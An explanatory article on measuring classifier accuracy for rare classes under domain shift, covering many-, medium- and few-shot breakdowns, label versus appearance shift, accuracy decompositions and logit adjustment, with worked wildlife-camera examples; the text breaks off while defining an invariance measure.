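# Accuracy on rare classes under domain shift: many-, medium- and few-shot breakdowns in robustness evaluation

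## What do many-, medium- and few-shot accuracy measure?

Many-, medium- and few-shot accuracy measure how well a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into a fixed list of classes, performs on classes with many, a moderate number of, or few training examples. Each score is the classifier's average accuracy over the classes in one of these groups. Researchers report the three scores alongside overall accuracy when some classes have far more training examples than others. Most of the evidence comes from image classification, so the examples here are images.

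Suppose a conservation group wants software that identifies the animal in a photograph from a motion-triggered camera. The training set has 4,000 photographs of deer, a few hundred each of foxes and boar, and a dozen of a rare wild cat. This distribution is long-tailed, meaning that a few classes have many examples and many classes have few. The classes with the most training examples are called head classes, and those with the fewest are called tail classes. Real datasets can be even more imbalanced. iNaturalist 2018, a dataset of species photographs that *LIFT+* (2025) uses as a benchmark, has 437,500 images of 8,142 species, with from 2 to 1,000 images per species.

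Now the group installs the software at a second reserve, where the cameras hang lower, the night pictures are in grey infrared, and the vegetation is different. Each reserve is a domain, meaning a source or setting of data, and the software has to work at the second with what it learned at the first. Researchers run real versions of this test. *Multi-Domain Long-Tailed Learning by Augmenting Disentangled Representations* (2022), for instance, includes results on TerraInc and iWildCam, two collections of wildlife-camera pictures.

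### Recall and balanced accuracy

This example uses only the deer and the cat to keep the numbers small. A test set from the first reserve has 950 photographs of deer and 50 of cats. The model labels 931 of the deer and 5 of the cats correctly, so its overall accuracy is 936 out of 1,000, or 93.6%.

Per-class recall, which many papers call per-class accuracy, is the share of a class's test examples that the model labels correctly. Here it is 98% for deer and 10% for cats. Balanced accuracy is the unweighted mean of the per-class recalls, here 54%. It gives the 50 cat pictures as much weight as the 950 deer pictures. If the test set had the same number of pictures of each animal, balanced accuracy and overall accuracy would be equal.

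Recall for a class doesn't count images of other classes that the model wrongly assigns to it. If the model labels a deer "cat", recall falls for deer but not for cats. A model that always answered "cat" would therefore score 100% on cats and 0% on deer. An average over all classes would include the 0% on deer, but an average over only the rare classes would leave it out if deer were a common class.

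Zhao, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from Neighbors*, write the same idea as an error to minimise in training. For each class, they take the probability that the model scores another class highest on an image of that class, and they add these probabilities up over all classes. Balanced accuracy is one minus the average of these probabilities.

### Label shift and domain shift

Write X for an input and Y for its class. The joint distribution, which gives the probability of meeting a particular input together with a particular class, splits into two factors:

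P(X, Y) = P(Y) P(X|Y)

P(Y) is how often each class occurs, and P(X|Y) describes what examples of a given class look like. Either can differ between the first reserve and the second.

A change in P(Y) is a label shift. Suppose cats are common at the second reserve, so that 1,000 photographs include 300 cats and 700 deer, and both animals look the same as before. The model still recognises 98% of deer and 10% of cats, but its overall accuracy drops from 93.6% to 71.6% because more of the photographs show cats.

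Domain shift is, broadly, any difference between the training and test domains. Here, unless stated otherwise, it means a change in P(X|Y), how examples of a class look, as with the infrared cat. Such a change can affect the recalls themselves, and the effect can differ between classes.

A new location usually changes both the class frequencies and the images within each class, and overall accuracy combines the two effects. Per-class recall helps separate them. It is computed only on images that truly belong to the class, so for a fixed model, a change in class frequencies alone doesn't affect it, apart from sampling noise. If recall for cats falls at the second reserve by more than sampling noise would explain, the pictures of cats have changed.

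### How ImageNet-LT and Places-LT came about

Listing the recall for each class works with two animals, but a list of a thousand recalls is hard to read, so researchers usually sort the classes into three groups. *Large-Scale Long-Tailed Recognition in an Open World* (Liu, Miao et al., 2019) introduced this grouping, along with two datasets that are still standard.

Liu and colleagues made ImageNet-LT and Places-LT by discarding images from larger datasets. ImageNet-LT comes from ImageNet-2012, a collection of photographs of objects in 1,000 classes. They set a size for each class according to a Pareto distribution, a power law with a few large values and many small ones, then picked that many of the class's images at random. They used a power value of 6, and a lower value would have made the class sizes more unequal. ImageNet-LT has about 115,800 training images, with 1,280 in the largest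 class and 5 in the smallest, a ratio of 256. They made Places-LT the same way from the 365 classes of Places, a collection of scenes such as kitchens and beaches. Its largest class has 4,980 images and its smallest has 5, a ratio of 996.

The 2019 paper lists Places-LT at 184,500 images, while later papers list 62,500. Liu and colleagues mention in the notes published with their code that Places-LT changed after its first version, which may explain the difference.

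Liu and colleagues also had to decide which classes would be large and which small. For Places-LT, they took the order from another release of Places whose class sizes were already uneven. For ImageNet-LT, they followed an older benchmark that had randomly divided the classes into 389 "base" and 611 "novel" ones, and made the base classes the 389 largest. Whether an ImageNet-LT class landed near the head or in the tail thus depended largely on chance and had little to do with how rare the object is in the world. This helps researchers, because a gap between common and rare classes is then more likely to come from the amount of data than from the tail classes being harder to recognise. In the forest, by contrast, the cat has few photographs because there are few cats, and perhaps because they avoid the open ground where cameras work best.

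Liu and colleagues tested on the original, balanced validation sets of ImageNet and Places. Every ImageNet-LT class has 50 test images (50,000 in total) and every Places-LT class has 100 (36,500 in total), regardless of how many training images the class has. For tuning, they used another 20 images per class from the original training sets.

### Computing the three numbers

By the usual convention, a class is many-shot if it has over 100 training examples, medium-shot if it has 20 to 100, and few-shot if it has under 20. Each of these groups is called a shot group.

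1. Count the training examples of each class.
2. Assign each class to a shot group by its count.
3. Run the model on the test set and work out the recall of each class.
4. Take the plain mean of the recalls within each group.

For the wildlife classifier, deer, foxes and boar would be many-shot classes and the cat would be a few-shot class. Steps 1 and 2 use only the training set, so the groups are the same for every model trained on it.

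*Long-Tailed Recognition Using Class-Balanced Experts* (Sharma, Yu and colleagues, 2020) reports the number of classes in each group. The test-image column below gives those counts multiplied by 50 or 100, the number of test images per class.

| Dataset | Shot group | Classes | Training images | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-LT | Many | 391 | 89,293 | 19,550 |
| ImageNet-LT | Medium | 473 | 24,910 | 23,650 |
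| ImageNet-LT | Few | 136 | 1,643 | 6,800 |
| Places-LT | Many | 132 | 52,862 | 13,200 |
| Places-LT | Medium | 162 | 8,834 | 16,200 |
| Places-LT | Few | 71 | 804 | 7,100 |

The few-shot classes of ImageNet-LT make up 13.6% of the classes and 1.4% of the training images, or about 12 images per class. Papers differ on how to group classes with exactly 100 or exactly 20 images. Sharma and colleagues count a class with exactly 100 images as many-shot, and *To Balance or Not to Balance* (2019) also puts classes with exactly 20 images in the few-shot group. Some datasets get different thresholds. For example, *Learning from Reduced Labels for Long-Tailed Data* (2024) uses 1,000 and 200 images for CIFAR-10-LT, which has only ten classes.

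Because the test set is balanced, overall accuracy is an average of the three group scores, weighted by the number of classes in each group. For ImageNet-LT this means

overall = 0.391 × many + 0.473 × medium + 0.136 × few

*LT-Soups* (2025), which presents a training method for long-tailed data, reports 81.2%, 76.1% and 70.7% for the three groups. The formula gives 77.4%, which matches the published overall accuracy. A plain mean would give 76.0%, which is wrong because the groups differ in size.

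The table lists that result with some older ones on ImageNet-LT. The two rows for ResNet-10, a small ten-layer network, come from Liu and colleagues' 2019 paper. The row for ResNet-50, a larger network of the same family, comes from the journal version, *Open Long-Tailed Recognition In A Dynamic World*, by Liu, Miao and colleagues.

| Model | Many | Medium | Few | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-10, plain model | 40.9 | 10.7 | 0.4 | 20.9 |
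| ResNet-10, Lifted Loss | 35.8 | 30.4 | 17.9 | 30.8 |
| ResNet-50, plain model | 64.0 | 33.8 | 5.8 | 41.6 |
| *LT-Soups*, ViT-B/16 | 81.2 | 76.1 | 70.7 | 77.4 |

The plain ResNet-10 gets 0.4% of the few-shot test images right, or about 27 out of 6,800. Guessing at random among 1,000 classes would get about 7 right. The larger ResNet-50 doubles overall accuracy but still gets only about 6% of the few-shot images right.

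Lifted Loss, in the second row, is a training objective that influences how close together the network places images of the same class and of different classes. Liu and colleagues combined it with sampling that takes class into account when filling each training batch, so the table doesn't separate the effects of the two. Together they raise few-shot accuracy by 17.5 percentage points and lower many-shot accuracy by about 5. Overall accuracy rises by 9.9 points, so the many-shot drop isn't visible from that figure alone. Liu and colleagues reported accuracy for each group to see in more detail how each method behaves.

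The procedure works only if the test classes also occur in training. Liu and colleagues also used a third dataset, MS1M-LT, which consists of photographs of faces. None of the people in its test set appear in its training set, so there was no count to sort by. Instead, they counted, for each test image, the training images that a recognition system scored as sufficiently similar, and drew the boundaries at five, two and one.

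When the training data come from several domains, a class can be common in one and rare in another. *On Multi-Domain Long-Tailed Recognition, Imbalanced Domain Generalization and Beyond* (2022) therefore applies the usual thresholds to domain-class pairs (one class in one domain) and adds a zero-shot group for pairs with no training examples. *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions* (2026) reports accuracy in the same four columns (many-, medium-, few- and zero-shot).

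### What "few-shot" and "median-shot" mean here

Here, "few-shot" describes a class that has little data within a larger training set, though the term has other meanings in machine learning. The model trains on all the classes together and has to choose among all of them at test time, so it can mistake a cat, which is rare in the training set, for a deer, which is common.

Few-shot learning is a separate task. According to Liu and colleagues, a few-shot learning method first trains on a balanced set of base classes, then receives 1 to 20 examples of each new class, and is scored only on the new classes. These new classes are as small as those in the tail of ImageNet-LT, but the method does not have to learn them from the same imbalanced dataset as the common classes. Few-shot prompting differs even more, because a user puts some worked examples into a language model's input without training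 the model.

Medium-shot is also called "median-shot", although the calculation doesn't involve a median. The 2019 paper and the result tables that Liu and colleagues published with their code both use "medium-shot", so the variant doesn't come from either. *To Balance or Not to Balance* calls the few-shot group "low shot", and *LIFT+* calls the three groups head, medium and tail classes.

### Why these scores do not yet measure domain shift

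All the accuracies in the table are measured on ImageNet's own validation set, whose images are of the same kind as the training images. P(X|Y) therefore stays practically the same between training and testing, but P(Y) changes a great deal. The largest class has 1,280 training images and the smallest has 5, while every class has the same number of test images. The standard benchmark thus contains a large label shift by design and essentially no domain shift.

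So the plain ResNet-10 fails on few-shot classes even when the test photographs resemble the training photographs. Its 0.4% few-shot accuracy can't be used to predict its accuracy on sketches or on photographs from another reserve. A balanced test set from the original domain also can't show whether few-shot classes lose more accuracy than many-shot classes when the domain changes.

Finding that out requires a second test set with the same classes but different-looking images. The model and the shot groups stay the same, so only steps 3 and 4 have to be repeated. Each group's new score then has to be compared with its old one, because a few-shot accuracy of 10% on sketches would be a large drop for a model that scored 70% on photographs but little change for one that scored 12%.

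## What can average accuracy hide when the domain changes?

Average accuracy can hide a collapse on rare classes, because each class affects the average only in proportion to its weight. A change of domain makes the average even harder to interpret, because the average then reflects both any label shift and the change in how the classes look.

### How much each class counts

Overall accuracy is a weighted average of the per-class recalls, and each class's weight is its share of the test examples:

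accuracy = sum over all classes of (share × recall)

The few-shot classes of ImageNet-LT make up 13.6% of its balanced test set, but they would make up only 1.4% of a test set that followed the training frequencies.

In *Focal-SAM*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned CLIP, a model pretrained on captioned images, on ImageNet-LT. One version reached 79.9% accuracy on many-shot classes, 70.5% on medium-shot classes, 51.0% on few-shot classes and 71.5% overall. If this model got every few-shot image wrong in a new domain but did as well as before on the other classes, its few-shot accuracy would fall from 51.0% to 0, while its overall accuracy would fall by only 6.9 points, to 64.6%. On a test set with the same class frequencies as the training set, overall accuracy would fall by 0.7 points.

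The overall score could also drop by 6.9 points if accuracy fell by 6.9 points on every class, or if it fell by an average of 17.7 points on the many-shot classes and did not change on the rest. The overall score would be 64.6% in all three cases.

Prati and de Faria (2026), in *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels*, point out that when every class has the same weight, accurate predictions on a common class can't hide a decline on a rare one. This holds well enough with three classes, where complete failure on one can lower mean recall by 33 points. With 1,000 classes, a class whose recall falls from 100% to 0 lowers the mean by 0.1 points, which is easy to miss.

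### Similar averages with different tails

The same arithmetic affects comparisons between models even without domain shift. Li and colleagues trained a 32-layer network (ResNet-32) in several ways on CIFAR-100-LT, a long-tailed version of the CIFAR-100 dataset of small photographs in 100 classes. In the version they used, the largest class has 100 times as many training images as the smallest. They tested each model on a balanced set of 10,000 images, with the usual thresholds for the shot groups.

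| Training method | Many | Medium | Few | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 69.2 | 41.6 | 9.0 | 41.5 |
| Cross-entropy with SAM | 72.7 | 41.8 | 7.0 | 42.2 |
| Cross-entropy with Focal-SAM | 73.8 | 44.2 | 8.9 | 44.0 |
| Logit-adjusted loss | 61.3 | 42.3 | 28.6 | 44.9 |

Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) usually trains a classifier by minimising the average cross-entropy loss over the training images. The logit-adjusted loss modifies cross-entropy to account for how common each class is. With this change, few-shot accuracy rises by 19.6 points, from 9.0% to 28.6%, while many-shot accuracy falls by 7.9 points and overall accuracy rises by 3.4 points. The overall figure understates the gain on rare classes and hides the drop on common ones.

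SAM, or sharpness-aware minimisation, looks for model parameters whose training loss stays low when the parameters change slightly. Adding it to cross-entropy raises the overall score from 41.5% to 42.2%, but few-shot accuracy drops from 9.0% to 7.0%. The overall scores in the table fit group weights of about 35%, 35% and 30%, so the change breaks down as follows:

0.35 × 3.5 + 0.35 × 0.2 − 0.30 × 2.0 = 0.7

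The gain on the many-shot classes raises overall accuracy by 1.2 points, and the loss on the few-shot classes lowers it by 0.6. Few-shot accuracy falls by two points, from about 270 correct answers out of 3,000 to about 210. A researcher who chose between these two models by overall accuracy would pick the one that is worse on rare classes.

Li and colleagues' method, Focal-SAM, penalises sharpness more for rarer classes. Focal-SAM with cross-entropy and the logit-adjusted loss alone are within a point of each other in overall accuracy, but they differ by almost 20 points on few-shot classes. Combining Focal-SAM with the logit-adjusted loss does better than either, reaching 32.5% on few-shot classes and 50.7% overall.

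A similar reversal occurs on ImageNet-LT. Among the ResNet-50 results that Li and colleagues list, the logit-adjusted loss with Focal-SAM reaches 54.3% accuracy overall and 34.4% on the few-shot classes. Weight balancing, an older method, is slightly less accurate overall, at 53.9%, but more accurate on the few-shot classes, at 41.5%.

### Why recall doesn't depend on the class mix

In the example of the deer and the cats, per-class recall stayed the same when only the class mix changed. The reason is that, for a fixed classifier f, the recall of class c is a conditional probability:

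recall of c = P(f(X) = c | Y = c)

The result depends on the classifier and on P(X|Y), but P(Y) doesn't appear in the formula.

The same reasoning covers mistakes. The proportion of deer that the model labels "cat" is also a probability given the true class, so it too stays the same when only the class mix changes. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) relies on this to estimate how common a class is in a set of unlabelled examples. The two-animal classifier from the opening example labels 10% of cats and 2% of deer "cat". At a reserve where it labels 44 pictures out of 1,000 "cat", the share of cats, p, has to satisfy

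0.10 p + 0.02 (1 − p) = 0.044

which gives p = 0.30, or 300 cats. This works only if the animals look the same at both reserves. If the cats there are harder to recognise, the formula gives too few of them.

A real change in recall therefore points to a change in P(X|Y), which covers appearance in a broad sense. Recall for deer can fall because the second reserve has more night pictures or more fawns, even if its cameras are identical. It can also fall because the labellers defined the class differently. Steady recall doesn't prove that nothing has changed, since images can look different without becoming harder to classify.

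Some evidence suggests that the distinction is useful in practice. Prati and de Faria compared programs that monitor a classifier as examples arrive one after another and raise an alarm if it seems to be getting worse. They used synthetic data streams and four real datasets. Alarms based on the overall error rate went off too often when only the class mix had changed. An alarm based on recall and specificity, with a separate memory for each class, did not give too many false alarms.

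Specificity is the share of examples outside a class that the model correctly does not assign to it. With two classes, it is the recall of the other class, so it likewise does not change when only the class proportions change. With more than two, it combines several other classes, so it can change when their proportions change. In that case, Prati and de Faria therefore use the full set of error proportions for each true class.

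### Splitting a drop in accuracy into two parts

If the shares and recalls are known in both domains, the change in accuracy splits exactly into an effect of class mix and an effect of recall. Write s and r for a class's share and recall in the old domain, and s′ and r′ for the same quantities in the new one. With sums over all classes, the two accuracies are

A = Σ s r and A′ = Σ s′ r′

Now add and subtract Σ s′ r, the accuracy that the old recalls would give with the new class mix. Rearranging gives

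A′ − A = Σ (s′ − s) r + Σ s′ (r′ − r)

The sum with (s′ − s) is the mix effect, in which the class shares change while the recalls stay at their old values. The sum with (r′ − r) is the recall effect, which weights each class's change in recall by its new share.

Suppose a model classifies pictures of deer, foxes and cats from two reserves. At the first reserve, 70% of the pictures show deer, 25% foxes and 5% cats, and the model's recalls are 90%, 70% and 40% respectively. At the second reserve, the recalls fall to 88%, 65% and 10%. The table gives the accuracy for several combinations, in the order deer, foxes, cats.

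| Class mix (%) | Recalls (%) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 70 / 25 / 5 | 90 / 70 / 40 | 82.5% |
| 70 / 25 / 5 | 88 / 65 / 10 | 78.35% |
| 30 / 30 / 40 | 90 / 70 / 40 | 64.0% |
| 30 / 30 / 40 | 88 / 65 / 10 | 49.9% |
| 85 / 13 / 2 | 88 / 65 / 10 | 83.45% |

If the class mix stays the same, average accuracy falls from 82.5% to 78.35%. This drop of about 4 points hides a 30-point drop for cats, which make up only 5% of the pictures.

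If the mix also changes to 30% deer, 30% foxes and 40% cats, accuracy is 49.9%, a loss of 32.6 points. The identity divides this loss as follows:

- mix effect: −0.40 × 90 + 0.05 × 70 + 0.35 × 40 = −18.5 points
- recall effect: 0.30 × (−2) + 0.30 × (−5) + 0.40 × (−30) = −14.1 points

More than half of the loss would have occurred even if the model had recognised each animal as well as before. Lower recall accounts for 14.1 points of the loss, 12 of them from cats.

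The last row of the table shows that a rise in accuracy can be misleading. With even more deer and fewer cats, accuracy rises to 83.45%, although recall has fallen for all three animals.

Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2022) measured the mix effect in *Few-Shot Adaptation of Pre-Trained Networks for Domain Shift*. They used PACS, which has seven classes of images in four styles: photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches. They trained on three styles, tested on the fourth, and repeated this for each style. The average accuracy was 83.1%. Without changing the model, they then removed test images so that the largest class had 10 or 100 times as many as the smallest. The average fell to 79.9% at the 10:1 ratio and 76.9% at 100:1. For sketches alone, it fell from 73.8% to 62.2% at 100:1. The remaining images came from the same test domains, so the drops reflect the new class mix, apart from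 chance in which images remained.

The calculation is much older than these experiments. Demographers and sociologists call it the Kitagawa method, and Oaxaca and Sierminska (2025), in *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa*, explain how it relates to a similar method named after Oaxaca and Blinder. One country can have a higher death rate than another because its people are older or because people of the same age die more often. Age groups correspond to classes, and death rates within them to recall.

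The results of all such splits depend on the order of the changes. The identity above changes the class mix first. If the recalls change first, the recall effect in the example is 4.15 points and the mix effect is 28.45 points. The total is still 32.6, but the class mix now seems to explain nearly all of it. The 9.95 points that move from the recall effect to the mix effect arise because cats became both common and hard to recognise. Some users of Kitagawa's method report this overlap as a third component. For rare classes, it is safer to publish the recalls as well, since they don't depend on the order.

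Researchers also use such splits outside image classification. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) splits the difference in accuracy between two patient subgroups into two parts, one due to label shift and one due to how well the model works for each subgroup. The label-shift part was large on a public sample of eICU, a database of intensive-care records.

*Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) instead separates changes in P(X), the overall distribution of inputs, from changes in P(Y|X), the probability of each outcome given the input. In its example, a model's accuracy falls from 70% in the state where it was trained to 61% in the target domain. This split suits predictions from a person's recorded characteristics, but it doesn't isolate changes in the class mix. If cats become more common, P(X) changes because there are more cat pictures, and P(Y|X)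 changes because a blurred shape in the grass is more likely to be a cat.

### Where the argument stops working

A shot group usually contains many classes, and its score is independent of the class mix only if those classes keep fixed weights. Suppose a few-shot group contains two classes with recalls of 60% and 10%. Their plain mean is 35% however many test images each class has. Pooling all the few-shot test images instead gives a score of 55% when nine out of ten show the easier class and 15% when nine out of ten show the harder one.

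Even the plain mean of per-class recall changes if some classes are missing from the new domain. Zhang and colleagues note that iWildCam, a collection of wildlife-camera images, has 182 classes, but only 102 occur in its test set and only 87 have five or more test images. Recall is undefined for a class without test images, because the calculation would divide zero by zero. Software may leave such a class out, or count it as 0 or 100%. In an example by Prati and de Faria, two of three classes have no confirmed labels. Leaving them out gives a mean recall of 87.5%, while counting them as zero gives 29.2%. A comparison between two domains should therefore use the classes that occur in both.

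Precision changes with the mix of classes. It is the share of images labelled "cat" that really show cats, so it depends on how many other animals there are to mistake for cats. At the first reserve in the opening example, the two-animal model labels 5 of 50 cats and 19 of 950 deer "cat", for a precision of 21%. With 300 cats and 700 deer, it labels 30 cats and 14 deer "cat", and precision rises to 68%, even though the model and the appearance of the animals are the same.

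The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rises for the same reason, from 13.5% to 17.4% for cats. This matters for wildlife pictures because iWildCam is usually scored by mean F1 over classes. A difference in that score between two groups of camera locations can come partly from which animals live there.

The choice of which images to label can also bias the comparison. Suppose rangers check only the pictures that the model labels "cat". Every real cat in those pictures is one the model found, so recall appears to be 100%, however many cats it missed. The images used to measure recall have to be a fair sample of each class, including those the model gets wrong.

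Finally, the classifier has to stay fixed. Some methods adjust the model using the test images, so its answer for one image can depend on the others tested with it. Zhang and colleagues tested one such method, test-time batch normalisation. Many networks use batch normalisation, which subtracts an average from each internal feature and divides by the feature's spread, with both values normally taken from training. The test-time version recalculates them for each batch of test images, which can correct for a change in style such as darker pictures.

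When the PACS test images arrived in random order in batches of 128, the method raised average accuracy slightly, from 83.1% to 84.3%. When the same images arrived sorted by class, its accuracy fell to 37.6%. The unadapted model scored 83.1% in both cases because it treats each image separately. Tent, a related method that also adjusts some of the model's parameters, fell from 86.4% to 37.1%.

This is likely because the average of a batch containing only dogs is the average dog, so subtracting it removes much of what distinguishes dogs from other classes. Zhang and colleagues saw a milder form of this on VisDA, a set of computer-generated and real images. They took two samples from the same domain, one with balanced classes and one with the original class mix, and normalised each with its own averages. Images of people then formed two separate clusters, depending on which sample they came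 from. For models that adapt in this way, a fall in recall may come from the order or mix of the test images, so the effect of the change in appearance has to be measured with both held constant.

### Why a bound on average risk says little about rare classes

The split into class mix and appearance also appears in theory. *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions* uses it to derive an upper limit on a model's risk in an unseen domain. Risk is the expected loss, so lower is better. The derivation begins with the same step as the identity above, with each class's risk in place of its recall, and arrives at

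R′ ≤ R + Σ |s′ − s| q + L Σ s′ W

R is the risk on the training domains and R′ is the risk in the new domain. For each class, q is its risk on the training domains, and W is the Wasserstein distance between its old and new features, which are the network's internal description of its images. This distance is the least average distance the old features would have to move to become the new ones. L is an upper limit on how fast the loss can change as the features move.

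The |s′ − s| term covers class frequencies. Because it uses absolute values, it counts every change in the mix as harmful, even a shift towards easier classes. In the three-animal example, with the error rate as the loss, the term allows for a 26.5-point drop in accuracy from the new mix, but the mix actually lowers accuracy by 18.5 points.

The feature term, L Σ s′ W, covers appearance. It multiplies each class's distance W by the class's share s′ of the new domain, so the features of a rare class could move a long way while the bound on average risk stayed low. If the term equals 0.05, then L W can be at most 0.07 for a class with 70% of the images. It can be as large as 1 for a class with 5% of them, and as large as 50 for one class in a balanced set of 1,000 classes.

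This term weights each class by its share of the new domain, so a class that was rare in training gets a large weight if it is common there. The cats, which make up 40% of the pictures at the second reserve, would get such a weight. But the new shares are generally unknown during training, when the bound is supposed to guide the choice of model.

The paper suggests that lowering the average training risk also lowers the risk of each class, and so limits the harm from a new class mix. For rare classes this link is weak. An inequality from Li and colleagues shows how weak it can be:

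balanced risk ≤ average risk ÷ (number of classes × share of the rarest class)

Balanced risk gives every class the same weight. It is at most the average risk divided by the product of the number of classes and the rarest class's share of the data. ImageNet-LT has 1,000 classes, and the rarest has 5 of the 115,846 training images, so the divisor is about 0.043 and the balanced risk could be about 23 times the average risk. An average loss of 0.1 would guarantee only that the balanced loss is below about 2.3. These are worst cases, and a real model may do much better, but a low average alone can't rule them out.

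The paper replaces the feature term with an alignment loss that a model can minimise, which is small when images of a class have similar features in different domains. The replacement also adds the diameter of the feature space, the greatest distance between any two points in it. Since W can never exceed that diameter, the new limit is no tighter than one set without any data.

The better support for the alignment loss is experimental. On VLCS, a benchmark that combines several photograph collections, the loss had a correlation of 0.69 with the gap in error between the unseen domain and the training domains. That gap is a difference between average errors, so the correlation does not show whether better alignment helps the rare classes.

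## Why might rare classes be more fragile under domain shift?

A rare class can lose more recall than a common one even when the images of both change in the same way. Four mechanisms could cause this: the classifier may favour frequent classes, it may be worse at ignoring irrelevant changes in rare classes, it may use the domain as a clue to the class, and it may have seen each rare class in too few settings. Several can act at once. Most experiments that isolate one mechanism use test images from the training domains, so applying their results to a new domain is partly an inference.

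### Bias towards frequent classes

ERM teaches a classifier how common each class is as well as what it looks like. For a rare and a common class, Bayes' rule separates the two:

ln [P(rare | x) / P(common | x)] = ln [P(x | rare) / P(x | common)] + ln [P(rare) / P(common)]

The first term on the right is the evidence in the image x, which is positive if the image looks more like the rare class. The second term depends only on class frequencies. If the common class has 100 times as many training examples, the second term is −ln 100, or about −4.6. The model then chooses the rare class only if the evidence for it exceeds 4.6.

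Suppose a clear picture of a cat gives evidence of 6 for "cat" over "deer". The class frequencies subtract 4.6, so the total is 1.4, which corresponds to an 80% probability of a cat. At the second reserve, infrared light weakens the evidence to 4. The total falls to −0.6 and the probability to 35%, so the model predicts "deer". The infrared picture still looks more like a cat than a deer, but the class frequencies outweigh that evidence. If the evidence in a deer picture weakens from 6 to 4 in the same way, the total in favour of "deer" falls from 10.6 to 8.6, and the model still classifies it correctly.

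Logit adjustment removes this handicap. A logit is the score that a network gives a class before it converts the scores into probabilities. Menon, Jayasumana and colleagues (2020), in *Long-Tail Learning via Logit Adjustment*, subtract the logarithm of each class's training frequency from its score:

adjusted score of class c = score of c − τ ln (frequency of c)

τ sets the strength of the correction. With τ = 1 and accurate probabilities, the frequency term disappears, so evidence of 4 is enough for the model to answer "cat". Networks often give inaccurate probabilities, so another value may work better. The correction can be applied after training or built into the loss, as in the logit-adjusted loss of the CIFAR-100-LT results above. That loss requires a larger gap between the scores when a rare class competes with a common one.

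Dividing P(Y|X) by P(Y) gives a quantity proportional to P(X|Y), so the adjusted model picks the class under which the image is most likely. With the true probabilities, this rule gives the lowest possible balanced error.

The argument for logit adjustment assumes that P(X|Y) is the same in training and testing, as *Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model* (2023) points out, and domain shift breaks that assumption. Logit adjustment changes the cat score by the same amount for every image. If infrared light lowers the evidence for "cat" from 6 to −1, the network's features resemble those of a deer, and the adjusted model still predicts "deer". A larger τ could correct this prediction, but the model would then also predict "cat" for every deer picture whose evidence for "deer" is less than 1.

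Features can fail in this way even without a new domain. *LIFT+* reports that fine-tuning all of CLIP's parameters lowered accuracy on tail classes, even with a logit-adjusted loss and a balanced starting classifier. The features of tail-class test images no longer matched those of the training images. Overall accuracy was lower than after training only the final classifier.

If frequency bias matters under domain shift, the extra errors should mostly be inputs mistaken for frequent classes. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) found a related tendency across eight datasets. The more easily a separate classifier could tell test inputs from training inputs, the closer the original network's predictions came to one constant answer. For a network trained with cross-entropy, that answer gives each class a probability equal to its share of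 the training set.

Kang and colleagues traced this to unfamiliar inputs producing smaller features in the later layers, which gave the network's constant terms more influence on the output. In the cat example, the evidence would shrink towards 0 while the −4.6 stayed the same.

One of the eight datasets consists of Amazon reviews, so the tendency isn't limited to images. However, Kang and colleagues enlarged the shift in the reviews by keeping only those that the model had misclassified. They did not build any of the datasets to be long-tailed, so the claim that predictions would drift towards head classes is an inference from their result.

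They also found exceptions, in which predictions moved away from the constant answer. This happened on digits altered to fool the network and on faces with speckled noise in an age-prediction task. The model predicted higher ages for noisier faces, perhaps because it had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles.

*Panda* (2025) also gives a reason for caution. It compares CLIP's average predicted probabilities with the true class proportions on CIFAR-10-C, a set of small photographs with 15 types of corruption, such as blur and noise. The gap was much larger than on the clean photographs. Because the ten classes are equally common, this means CLIP predicted some classes too often rather than spreading its predictions evenly. Class frequency in the dataset can't be the reason, but frequency in pretraining could play a part if CLIP saw some of the classes more often.

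Wildlife cameras provide more direct evidence. In *Benchmarking NACTI Species Recognition in Long-Tailed Regimes*, Liu and Burghardt (2026) trained a ResNet-50 on NACTI, a North American collection with 48 animal classes in which cows make up over half of the images. They kept at most 100,000 images per class. Their best model, trained with the LDAM loss, which uses larger margins for rarer classes, reached 99.4% accuracy on held-out NACTI images. However, the cameras take bursts of similar frames, and some bursts were probably split between the training and test sets.

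On nine species from ENA-Detection, a separate collection, the same model's accuracy was 52.6%. It recognised none of the 63 horses and none of the 427 wild turkeys. It labelled 28 horses "domestic cow" and 19 "red deer", both frequent classes. It labelled 113 turkeys "wild boar", also a frequent class, but it labelled 193 "unidentified bird", a mistake that resemblance explains better than frequency does.

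Other results are evidence against frequency as the main cause. All nine species belong to the tail of NACTI, yet recall ranged from 0% for horses to 88% for coyotes. On a third collection, Missouri Camera Traps, the LDAM model recognised almost no wild boar, although it is a head class.

Liu and Burghardt suggest that LDAM restricts head classes too much, and that a schedule for lowering the learning rate makes this worse. But recall for wild boar was already 0 without the schedule. The schedule also lowered accuracy on this collection from 33.5% to 31.9% with ordinary cross-entropy, which doesn't use LDAM's margins.

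A cleaner test would be to apply logit adjustment to a trained ERM model and measure recall again in the new domain. If the model then recognised horses, frequency bias would explain the drop in their recall. If it still labelled them as cows, the problem would be in the features.

### Weaker invariance in small classes

A classifier is invariant to a change if its output stays the same when the change occurs. Many changes are unrelated to the class. Poor light, for example, affects pictures of deer and cats alike, so a network could in principle learn from thousands of deer pictures to ignore it in pictures of cats.

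Zhou, Tajwar and colleagues (2022) tested whether this happens in *Do Deep Networks Transfer Invariances Across Classes?*. They made three long-tailed variants of Kuzushiji-49, a dataset of handwritten Japanese characters in 49 classes. They rotated every image by a random angle in the first variant, replaced the black background with a random shade of grey in the second, and thickened or thinned the strokes in the third. They changed each training image only once, so in the rotated variant the network saw a class with five images at only five angles.

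Each variant had 7,864 images, with class sizes falling from 4,828 to 5 according to a power law. Under that law, about two thirds of the classes had fewer than 20 images. Zhou and colleagues repeated the process with 30 random orderings of the classes, so the same character had many images in some training sets and few in others. This kept the difficulty of particular characters from being mistaken for an effect of class size.

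They measured invariance with the expected Kullback-Leibler divergence, or eKLD:

eKLD = E [ Σ P(j|x) ln ( P(j|x) / P(j|x′) ) ]

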